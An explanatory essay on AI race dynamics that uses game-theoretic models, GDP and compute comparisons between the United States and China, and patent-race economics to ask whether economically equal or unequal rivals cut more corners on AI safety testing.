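# How the relative economic size of rivals changes their incentives to cut corners on AI safety

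## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most advanced AI systems, and governments increasingly treat their success as economically and strategically important. Before releasing a system, a developer can spend time and money on safety work, such as testing whether the system would help someone build a weapon or whether users can get around its safeguards. This work delays the release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, warns that a company that holds a model back for further tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Countries may face a similar choice, particularly if they think other countries are taking less care.

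The strength of this pressure may depend on the rivals' relative economic size, measured by revenue for companies and GDP for states. The question is whether rivals cut corners more when they are economic equals, when one is far ahead, or when one of them believes that the race is close. Cutting corners means developing or deploying a system with less safety work than the developer would choose if it had no rival. A company that would test for only a week even without a rival is not cutting corners by testing for a week, even if a week is too short.

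### Two companies and one test

Suppose that companies A and B have each finished a new model, and that each can test it for six months or release it after a few days. Both durations come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, The Decoder's account of a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months but gave testers only days with its later model o3. The newspaper had eight sources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They described thinner testing with fewer resources, and some said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. It is harder to establish whether this was cutting corners in the strict sense, since nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have tested o3 without rivals. Companies with rivals also sometimes hold a model back. Ray's *OpenAI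 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI declined to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

A and B face a dilemma only if there is a speed–safety trade-off, meaning that time or effort spent on safety lowers the chance of winning the race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) includes a simple version in a game where a safe move takes a company forward by 1 unit and an unsafe move by 1.5. After five rounds, a company that always moves safely is at 5, while one that always moves unsafely is at 7.5. If testing made development faster, for example by catching faults early, competition would push companies to do more of it.

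In that game, the careless company risks only its own winnings. AI developers may also create a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one developer creates and all rivals bear. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month amounts to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. Gan also points out that each company bears only part of the hazard that its own speed adds.

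Suppose, using invented figures, that companies A and B are each worth $100 billion and that a disaster would destroy both. An early release adds two percentage points to the chance of disaster, so it costs each company an expected $2 billion. If one company releases early while the other is still testing, it also takes $3 billion of business from the other. If both release early, neither takes business from the other. The table gives each company's expected gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with the case in which both test.

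| | B tests for six months | B releases in days |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for six months | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B +1 |
| A releases in days | A +1, B −5 | A −4, B −4 |

If B tests, A does better by releasing early (+1 against 0). If B releases early, A still does better by releasing early (−4 against −5). The same is true for B, so both release early and end up at −4, although each would get 0 if both tested. This is an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no rival can gain by changing only its own choice. The companies can reach it gradually. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams that reduce their safety little by little in response to one another.

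The result depends on the numbers. If an early release adds four percentage points of risk instead of two, it costs the company $4 billion to gain $3 billion, and both companies test. Some situations also have more than one equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) show in *Racing to Ruin* that when the risk is high compared with the profit from continuing, a firm may prefer to stop if and only if its rival stops too. They were motivated by an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause as well, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

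### How much losing hurts, and how much a lead is worth

The table measures everything in dollars, but rivals may also care who wins. Enmity, *e*, is how much worse it is for a team to lose a race that ends safely than to win it. Armstrong and colleagues value a team's own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

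Suppose a team faces a rival whose system is perfectly safe, and the team will certainly lose if it is careful and certainly win if it is reckless. If its enmity toward the rival is *e*, losing is worth 1 − *e*. Winning with a probability *p* of disaster is worth 1 − *p*, so the team prefers recklessness whenever *p* is smaller than *e*. With an enmity of 0.1 it accepts a risk of disaster of up to 10 percent, and with an enmity of 0.9 a risk of up to 90 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In this example, tolerating such a risk would require an enmity of at least 0.1, which is not extreme. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) illustrate how enmity differs between allies and adversaries. They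 think that if the United States were developing a new weapon, the United Kingdom would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up, while Russia might.

Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, represent it by a number *m*. A state's performance *k* is its research capability minus its investment in safety, and state *i* beats state *j* with probability

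1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*ᵢ − *k*ⱼ))).

A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning at *m* = 1, a 73 percent chance at *m* = 10 and a 99 percent chance at *m* = 50. Luck largely decides the winner when *m* is low, as it might be in a search for an idea nobody has had yet. A high *m*, where the better performer almost always wins, is more plausible if the new technology improves on an old one.

Even between equally capable states, the incentive to cut safety depends on both enmity and decisiveness (*m*). Suppose two such states start at full safety, and one considers a cut that gives it a lead of 0.1 and, if it wins, a 10 percent chance of disaster. With an enmity of 1 and *m* = 10, the cut raises its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.66. With the same enmity and *m* = 1, the payoff falls to 0.47, because the state takes on the risk but barely improves its chance of winning. With an enmity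 of 0.2, the cut lowers the payoff from 0.90 to 0.87 even at *m* = 10.

### What "equal" can mean

People who call two rivals equal may have any of four things in mind, and the four can come apart.

Relative economic size is one rival's economic resources divided by the other's. For states, this means GDP, and for firms, it means revenue and capital. The ratio can change quite fast. If a challenger has 70 percent of a dominant state's GDP and grows at 5 percent a year while the dominant state grows at 2 percent, it catches up in about twelve years. Scholars of great-power politics use the term "overtaking" for when a faster-growing challenger passes a dominant state in total power, which includes GDP.

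Or they may mean equal AI budgets. If two states each have a GDP of $20 trillion, but one spends 1 percent of it on AI and the other 0.1 percent, their AI budgets are $200 billion and $20 billion. A smaller economy can also match a larger one's AI budget by spending a larger share of its GDP on AI.

They may also mean equal capability, where the rivals' systems are about equally good. Rivals with the same budget can build unequal systems if one has more experienced engineers, better chips or more data. The leader is the rival ahead in capability, the laggard is the rival behind, and the capability gap, written Δ, is the leader's technical advantage over the laggard. Parity is rough equality between rivals, and the term is unclear unless one specifies whether they are equal in economic size or in capability.

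Finally, believed equality, or perceived parity, is a rival's belief that the two sides are roughly equal, whether or not they are. Something close to this belief drove the American effort to build an atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute part of its haste to uncertainty about Germany's progress, and they cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

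Most of the formal work is about capability, which limits what it can show about economies. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random. Stafford and colleagues start with technical knowledge and mention economic factors as one influence on how far a state can turn capability into an advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to connecting capability and economics. They suggest treating research capability as determined by GDP and military spending, but the economy plays no separate part after that. A result about equally capable rivals applies to equally rich ones only to the extent that money reliably turns into capability.

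Making all rivals richer is a different change from making one richer than another. A company with $10 billion facing one with $5 billion has twice its rival's resources, and so does a company with $100 billion facing one with $50 billion. But the second pair can build far more powerful systems and pay for far more testing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. It finds that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner in expectation, but that their effect on the risk of catastrophe changes sign once the number of firms passes a critical value.

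### Firms and states

Rivals may be firms or states, which have different things to lose if a rival wins. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose profits rise with their own capability and fall with the other's. A firm's own capability has the stronger effect, so both firms earn more when they advance equally. For instance, if one unit of progress raises the logarithm of a firm's own profit by 0.5 and lowers the logarithm of its rival's by 0.3, both profits rise by 22 percent when each firm advances one unit, while a firm that stands still as its rival advances one unit loses 26 percent. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the model includes no other harm from it. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

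States care about security and rank. Rank is relative, so in the race modeled by Emery-Xu and colleagues, if two states improve their performance by the same amount, each is as likely to win as before. States can also have more at stake than any firm. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the case for an American race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. Such a state has a strong reason to hurry and an equally strong reason to fear causing a disaster itself. Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that seem to justify the race also imply that it is extremely dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their results for firms might apply to the United States and China, but they do not prove this.

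### Three possible answers

One answer is that parity is most dangerous. Between close rivals, a small cut in safety can decide who wins. A rival far ahead can be careful without much risk of losing, and one far behind would have to take an enormous risk to have any chance. Armstrong and colleagues reach this conclusion about parity in capability, for teams that know each other's capabilities, and find that the leader's safety rises in proportion to the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who also study parity in capability, find that states cut safety drastically when they discover that they are close and compete less when they discover that they are far apart.

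Another possibility is that the greatest danger comes from a laggard within reach of the leader. Stafford and colleagues compare the rivals to runners in a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck have a fair chance of winning honestly and something to lose if they are caught cheating, while runners far behind give up. A runner a little way back can win, but only by cutting across the track. People seem to behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who were behind tended more strongly to choose the unsafe option. The two answers conflict most plainly over what happens when a laggard catches up. If parity is the greatest danger, catching up raises the risk. Stafford and colleagues find that it lowers the risk when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, and raises it when enmity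 is moderate or the laggard is weak.

That dependence on enmity suggests the remaining answer, that relative size matters little compared with enmity, decisiveness and the number of rivals. Whether the two equal states above cut safety depended only on *e* and *m*. Theorists disagree about the effect of the number of rivals. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually add to the danger, and Gan finds that more labs make each lab race harder. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety towards speed. Polborn, one of those colleagues, had reached a different view a year earlier in a paper he wrote alone. *Competitively irresponsible* (2025) finds that the danger comes from going from one competitor to two, and that further competitors make everyone less reckless. In its model, all players settle on the same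 level of activity even if they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can be an equilibrium.

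## How economic size becomes a position in the AI race

An economy affects an AI race through spending. Part of its income becomes an AI budget, which pays for chips, electricity and engineers, and the engineers use the chips to build systems that may or may not be better than a rival's. Most race models start with capability, the result of this process. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead combines computing power, research progress and GDP into a single capability gap, Δ, between two states. This keeps the model simple, but a state can lead in one of these and trail in another, and then even the sign of Δ depends on how they are weighted.

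### Whether China has reached parity

The United States and China are the obvious pair to compare, and their relative economic size depends on the measure used. At market exchange rates, China is well behind. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a ranking based on the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts, puts 2026 GDP at $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China, or 66 percent of the American figure. The think tank Defense Priorities (2021) expected China to pass the United States on this measure within a decade, but that now looks unlikely. Statistics Times (2026) gives this year's growth rates as 4.16 percent for China and 2.10 percent for the United States. At those rates, China would need about 21 more years to catch up, if exchange rates and inflation don't shift the comparison.

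Measuring GDP at purchasing power parity (PPP) reverses the order and puts China first. PPP values both countries' output at the same prices, so a haircut counts the same in Shanghai as in Chicago. On this measure, China's GDP in 2026 is about $44.6 trillion, 136 percent of the American figure. According to Statistics Times, China overtook the United States in 2014.

The political scientist Michael Beckley (2018) argues in *The power of nations* that both totals exaggerate the power of poor, populous countries, because they count a country's wealth and military assets without deducting what it pays to police, protect and serve its people. The National Interest's *America Retains Long-Term National Advantages Over China* explains that population is the main source of these costs, so Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per head, which equals GDP² / population. China has 0.66 times the GDP of the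 United States at market rates and about 4.1 times the population, so its score is 0.66² / 4.1, or about 11 percent of the American one.

| Measure | China as a percentage of the United States, 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDP at market rates | 66 |
| GDP at purchasing power | 136 |
| GDP × GDP per head, market rates | 11 |
| GDP × GDP per head, purchasing power | 45 |

Depending on the measure, China passed parity with the United States twelve years ago, is two thirds of the way there, or is nowhere near it. DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead* argues that PPP is generally the more useful gauge of economic power. This is only partly right for AI, because developers buy some things at world prices and others at local ones. Suppose China spends $100 billion on AI, with $60 billion going to chips at world prices and $40 billion to local wages, buildings and electricity. Chinese goods and services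 cost on average a little under half as much as American ones, so the $40 billion buys what would cost about $83 billion in the United States. The whole budget is then worth about $143 billion at American prices, between the $100 billion at market exchange rates and the $207 billion at PPP. The real value is probably below $143 billion, because top engineers in China can earn closer to an American salary.

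Beckley's index fits a long war better than a race between a few laboratories. For a given GDP, the index falls as population rises. A government does have to feed and police its population before it can fund anything else, but a company doesn't, and a larger population also contains more potential engineers, which the index doesn't account for.

### From GDP to an AI budget

A simple formula gives the first link in the chain:

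AI budget = GDP × share of GDP spent on AI.

If an economy of $20 trillion spends 0.5 percent of its GDP on AI and a rival of $30 trillion spends 1.5 percent, their AI budgets are $100 billion and $450 billion. The smaller economy is two thirds the size of its rival, but its AI budget is only 22 percent as large. To match the rival's budget, it would have to spend 2.25 percent of its GDP.

A share of 1.5 percent is plausible. In early 2026 Alphabet, the parent company of Google, forecast capital spending of $175–185 billion for the year. Amazon forecast about $200 billion and Meta $115–135 billion. The midpoints add up to $505 billion, about 1.5 percent of American GDP, although some of the money goes to warehouses and other non-AI projects, and some is spent abroad. Roussel and colleagues mention Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion. Alibaba announced that sum for three years,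 so it comes to about $18 billion a year, a tenth of Alphabet's forecast. That ratio is far more lopsided than the ratio of American to Chinese GDP, but it compares only two firms, and other Chinese companies also invest heavily.

Governments can also change the share directly, and much faster than they can change GDP. In May 2024, China set up its third national chip fund with a registered capital of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly 0.2 percent of one year's GDP. But officials may back the wrong companies, and a new chip factory takes years to produce anything.

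### From the budget to chips, power and staff

A rich country can buy AI chips only if somebody is willing to sell them. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, responded by designing versions for the Chinese market that exchanged data with one another more slowly. A year later the department restricted those as well. In April 2025 it extended the licence requirement to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, but it let sales resume that summer. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds.

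Controls like these weaken the link between wealth and computing power. If they force a country to use chips that deliver half as much computing per dollar, its $100 billion chip budget buys only as much computing as $50 billion would have bought without them. Relaxing the controls lets the same budget buy more, and neither change can be predicted from GDP. Over time, the controls may also strengthen the country's own chipmakers by giving them customers who can't buy from Nvidia.

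Computing power is distributed much more unevenly than GDP. In data that the research group Epoch AI collected up to March 2025, about 75 percent of the capacity of the world's known AI supercomputers was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China. China thus had about a fifth as much capacity as the United States, though its economy was about two thirds as large. These shares are rough, because the data covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total capacity and Chinese operators disclose little. Electricity is less likely to hold China back, because China generates more than twice as much as the United States.

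Could a rival make up for missing chips with more engineers? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed, in which progress in AI software is proportional to

labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45.

R&D compute is the computing power a developer uses to test ideas rather than serve customers. With equal labor and a fifth of the R&D compute, a rival advances at 48 percent of the leader's speed. To match the leader's speed, it needs about 3.7 times as much labor. The formula behind these figures may overstate the rival's prospects, because it assumes that more people can always make up for missing chips. Tadepalli points out that researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work.

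AI systems can now do some of this labor, which complicates the calculation. According to Tadepalli, the evaluation group METR attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for them, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this extra compute is counted. If that is right, chips remain a bottleneck, and controls on them remain partly effective.

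### From computing power to capability

Even a large advantage in compute produces a fairly small lead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. On this scale the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best available model improves by about 0.55 units a year. They then relate a model's capability *C* to *F*, the number of operations used in training it:

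*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*.

The term *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms, and *k* for how much capability rises with compute. To estimate *k*, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, where the algorithms and data stay the same. Their estimates averaged 0.168.

Because the formula is logarithmic, the gap between two rivals depends on the ratio of their training compute, and even a big ratio produces a modest gap. The table applies the formula to rivals with equally good algorithms and converts the gap into months at 0.55 units a year.

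| Laggard's training compute, as a percentage of the leader's | Capability gap Δ | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| 22 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 17 |

Compute predicts how far Chinese models trail American ones much better than GDP does. If China's training compute were in the same proportion to America's as its GDP at market exchange rates, the formula would put its models about six weeks behind. If the proportion matched GDP at purchasing power parity instead, they would be about a month ahead. With a fifth of America's compute, the formula gives a lag of six months. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen. The close match between the six-month and seven-month figures is partly luck,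 because neither country puts all its compute into one model. The estimates of *k* also ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which alone could put the predicted lag anywhere from four to seven months.

Economies of very different sizes can still be close in the AI race. The smaller economy in the earlier example has only 22 percent of its rival's AI budget, but if its training compute is in the same proportion, it is less than six months behind.

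### Better algorithms and who gets them

Developers also learn to train equally good models with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, with a very wide range of 1 to 50. With training compute held constant, better algorithms would add about 0.3 of the yearly 0.55 units. A laggard that started 0.25 units behind and obtained every new algorithm but no more chips would therefore match the leader's present model in about ten months. But the leader would also be improving, and its lead would grow by 0.25 units every year, equal to five to six months of progress at the frontier.

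Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have been the main source of capability growth in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. Many companies and nearly any government with an interest in AI could afford that.

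*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, concluded that this was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a smaller, unmonitored cluster might soon be enough for a dangerous system. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models could still have used more, because the claim was only about "most" models.

The final training run is only part of the cost. Someone has to discover the algorithms first, which takes many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. So a poorer rival may be able to afford the training run but not the research behind it. Its position in the race then depends on how much of that research it can copy.

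Developers know this and guard their methods. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy protects a lead, which a developer might use to make time for safety work, but it also makes it easier for rivals to misjudge the gap.

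The work that developers publish is valuable. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient, or about 1.9 times a year, for anyone using the public data and papers. That is well short of the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found among leading models. Secret methods may explain some of the difference. Scale may also explain some of it, since Patel and Han stopped at 10¹⁹ operations. They also looked only at pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

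A published method can also be worth less to a developer with less compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a technique that activates only part of a model at a time. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If two rivals read the same paper, the richer one would then gain much more from it, so copying narrows the gap less when their computing budgets are further apart.

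### The leading companies

The link between economic size and capability is even looser among companies. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was just over $400 billion, while OpenAI's had reached an annual rate of about $20 billion by the end of that year. Yet Ho and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the ten best models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. Elon Musk founded xAI only in 2023, and its Grok 4 scored the same as OpenAI's o3.

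A state can't easily spend more than a few percent of its GDP on AI, but a company can spend more than its revenue for as long as investors cover the difference. OpenAI raised $40 billion in one funding round in 2025, about twice its annual revenue at the end of that year. The capital a young company can raise is therefore a better guide to its AI budget than its sales are. This capital is less dependable than a state's GDP, because investors can withdraw their support much faster than an economy shrinks.

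How close two companies are also depends on the task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted. They also found that, on a test involving images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Two companies with the same overall score can therefore each be ahead in the market they care about most.

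## Why close rivals spend less on safety

Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between teams that know one another's capabilities gives the clearest reason to think that a race is most dangerous when rivals are equally capable. In the model, economic size matters only insofar as it adds to capability.

### A race between two teams

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the higher score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with *s* = 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one. As before, a team values its own safe victory at 1, its rival's at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

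Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The laggard can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it on average. Or it can lower its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which wins the race and is worth almost *s* − Δ. It is indifferent between losing and undercutting when

*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With any more safety, the laggard would undercut it and win, and with any less, it would take an unnecessary risk. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without the algebra. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster.

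| Capability gap Δ | Risk at *e* = 0.5 | Risk at *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

The surprising result in the top row follows from many small steps. Suppose two equal teams with an enmity of 0.5 both start at full safety. Each has an even chance of winning and expects a payoff of 0.75. If one team drops to 0.99, it is certain to win and expects 0.99. The other then drops to 0.98, and so on. At any shared safety level *s*, staying tied is worth 0.75*s* and slightly undercutting the other team is worth almost *s*, so neither team has a reason to stop before zero.

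A leader safety of Δ/*e* is the safest outcome the model allows. A laggard that is going to lose anyway is no worse off for lowering its own safety, and if it does, the leader has to stay low too. With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, any leader safety from 0.1 to 0.2 is an equilibrium, provided the laggard sits exactly 0.1 below and the leader wins ties. The less safe equilibria are less plausible, because the laggard would have to choose a safety level at which it would regret winning. In every equilibrium, though, a leader with a very small gap is very unsafe.

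The formula measures Δ in units of safety, so the gap that a lead in months represents depends on how much time safety adds. If full safety takes twelve months longer than no safety, a lead of 1.2 months is a gap of 0.1. If it takes only three months longer, the same lead is a gap of 0.4, and the risk at *e* = 0.5 falls from 80 to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues represent this with µ, the top of the range from which they randomly draw each team's capability. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, their formula gives an average risk of 42 percent at µ = 1 and 12 percent at µ = 4. Speeding up safety work therefore has much the same effect as lengthening the lead.

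This also gives a rough way to include economic size. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) interprets a team's capability as the product of its talent, money and other resources. By the formula in the previous section, a laggard with 66 percent of the leader's training compute is about 1.5 months behind. If full safety takes twelve months, the gap is 0.125, and the risk at *e* = 0.5 is 75 percent. A laggard with 20 percent of the leader's compute is six months behind, which is enough for the leader to be completely safe.

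In the formula, risk also depends on enmity, and Bova and colleagues study one way to reduce it. Under a windfall clause, developers promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI, so a team loses less if its rival wins. Suppose the winner must donate half its gains to causes that both teams value 90 percent as much as their own profits. The effective enmity then falls from 0.5 to about 0.26, and at a gap of 0.1 the risk falls from 80 to 62 percent.

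### When luck also matters

In this race the higher score always wins, but closeness also strengthens the incentive to cut safety when luck plays a part. Suppose a rival's chance of winning, *p*, is its own speed divided by the sum of both speeds. Increasing its speed by 1 percent then raises its chance by about *p*(1 − *p*) percentage points. The gain is 0.25 points for evenly matched rivals and 0.09 points when one rival has a 90 percent chance of winning.

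A 10 percent gain in speed raises the chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent for one of two equal rivals, but only from 90 to 90.8 percent for a favorite and from 10 to 10.9 percent for its rival. Inequality weakens the incentive equally for both sides, because if one rival's chance of winning is *p*, the other's is 1 − *p*. If cutting safety harms a rival equally whatever its position, both have less reason to cut it when they are far apart. But if only the winner suffers that harm, a laggard risks little by cutting safety, and it no longer follows that a laggard will be careful.

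Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, confirm this pattern of effort in one standard contest. If the prize is worth 1, equal rivals each put in 0.25, but when one rival's effort counts nine times as much as the other's, each puts in 0.09. They also show that this result is much less general than economists often suppose. In most of the models they examine, the two rivals don't both reduce their effort as they become less equal, and in some the total effort rises.

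How the inequality arises can also matter. Suppose two equal rivals each put in 0.25 of effort. If effort becomes half as expensive for one of them, it puts in 0.44 and its rival 0.22, so total effort rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If effort instead becomes twice as expensive for one of them, it puts in 0.11 and its rival 0.22, so the total falls to 0.33. The stronger rival's odds of winning are two to one in both cases. If money makes effort cheaper, a gap may speed up the race when it opens because the stronger rival gets richer, and slow it down when it opens because the weaker rival gets poorer.

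Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, tested the theory on 4,776 professional darts matches between more than 400 players. They used the draw, which pairs stronger players with weaker ones partly at random. As the difference in skill grew, the weaker player threw worse, as the theory predicts, but the stronger player didn't ease off and on average threw slightly better. Brox and Goller suggest that favorites may choke in close matches or fear the regret of losing to someone much weaker. Darts players can't trade safety for speed, so this is only indirect evidence, but it gives some reason to doubt that a leader far ahead of its rivals will slow down.

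### When the laggard gives up

In the 1980s, economists asked when a firm that is behind in a patent race stops trying. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, compares this to a running race in which running is painful. A runner who starts well behind may decide that effort is futile, which lets the leader run at a comfortable pace.

Even a small lead can keep a rival from competing. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues model two firms whose chance of a discovery grows with their experience, and a patent worth pursuing for one firm but not for two. If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other never competes. The early firm will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. After that it won't quit, so the late firm would have to, and is better off not starting. This is true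 even if the late firm has almost as good a chance of making the discovery first.

The late firm stays in the race only if it has some hope of becoming the favorite, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. It can leapfrog through a lucky breakthrough in multi-stage research or by sprinting before the leader notices. In their model of sprinting, a firm can take one step per period, or two steps at more than double the cost, and it sees its rival's moves only afterwards. The table shows what the firms do near the finish.

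| Laggard's distance behind | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Two steps | Two steps |
| One step | One or two steps, at random | Two steps or quits, at random |
| Two or more steps | One step | Quits |

Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 4 and two steps cost 10. If both firms are one step from the finish, both always hurry. If the leader needs one step and the laggard two, the leader hurries 80 percent of the time and the laggard quits 88 percent of the time. If the laggard is another step behind, the race is over.

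In other models, effort changes more gradually with the gap between rivals. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader makes more effort than the laggard and that efforts increase as the gap shrinks. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) finds that both firms speed up when the laggard catches up in a two-stage race. But in most of its simulations where the laggard stayed in the race, the firm that took the lead also sped up, because it was closer to the prize. The laggard slowed down, so the gap seems to discourage mainly the weaker side.

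Harris and Vickers (1985) show in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* that whether a rival gives up depends on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress, as well as on who is ahead in research. A firm that is further from the finish can drive out one that is nearer if it values the prize enough. Vickers suggests that an incumbent monopolist will often want a patent more than a newcomer does, because it has a monopoly to protect. This gives an established company an advantage that a comparison of capabilities would miss.

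None of these patent models includes safety. They show that close rivals try harder, but this leads to cutting corners only if the rivals gain some of the extra speed by doing less safety work. A rich developer may respond to a close rival by hiring engineers and renting chips, while one that has run out of money may have little left to cut except testing. Two equally capable rivals can therefore respond differently to the same pressure because they differ in economic size.

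### When both rivals would suffer the disaster

One might expect rivals to slow down if the possible disaster is terrible enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that equal rivals won't, because each would suffer the disaster whether it or its rival caused it. Tan's model has two players racing to deploy AGI. Their payoffs are

deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

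deploying second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

*V* is the value of the AGI, π the probability that it is safe, *D* the loss each player suffers in a disaster, and *I* the cost of deployment. *S* is the share of the value that goes to the second player, which Tan assumes is close to zero. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them.

As an invented example, suppose the AGI is worth $500 billion, deployment costs $90 billion, the AGI is 90 percent likely to be safe, and the loser gets nothing. The table shows each player's expected payoff in billions of dollars.

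| | Disaster costs each $9 trillion | Disaster costs each $18 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −540 | −1,440 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −900 | −1,800 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 360 | 360 |

Both options are terrible, but deploying first is always $360 billion better than deploying second. In this example, a player prefers to deploy first once the AGI is worth more than $100 billion. With the smaller disaster, however, deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the AGI is worth more than $1,100 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling the cost of the disaster widens the region by raising its upper end to $2,100 billion, while the lower end stays at $100 billion.

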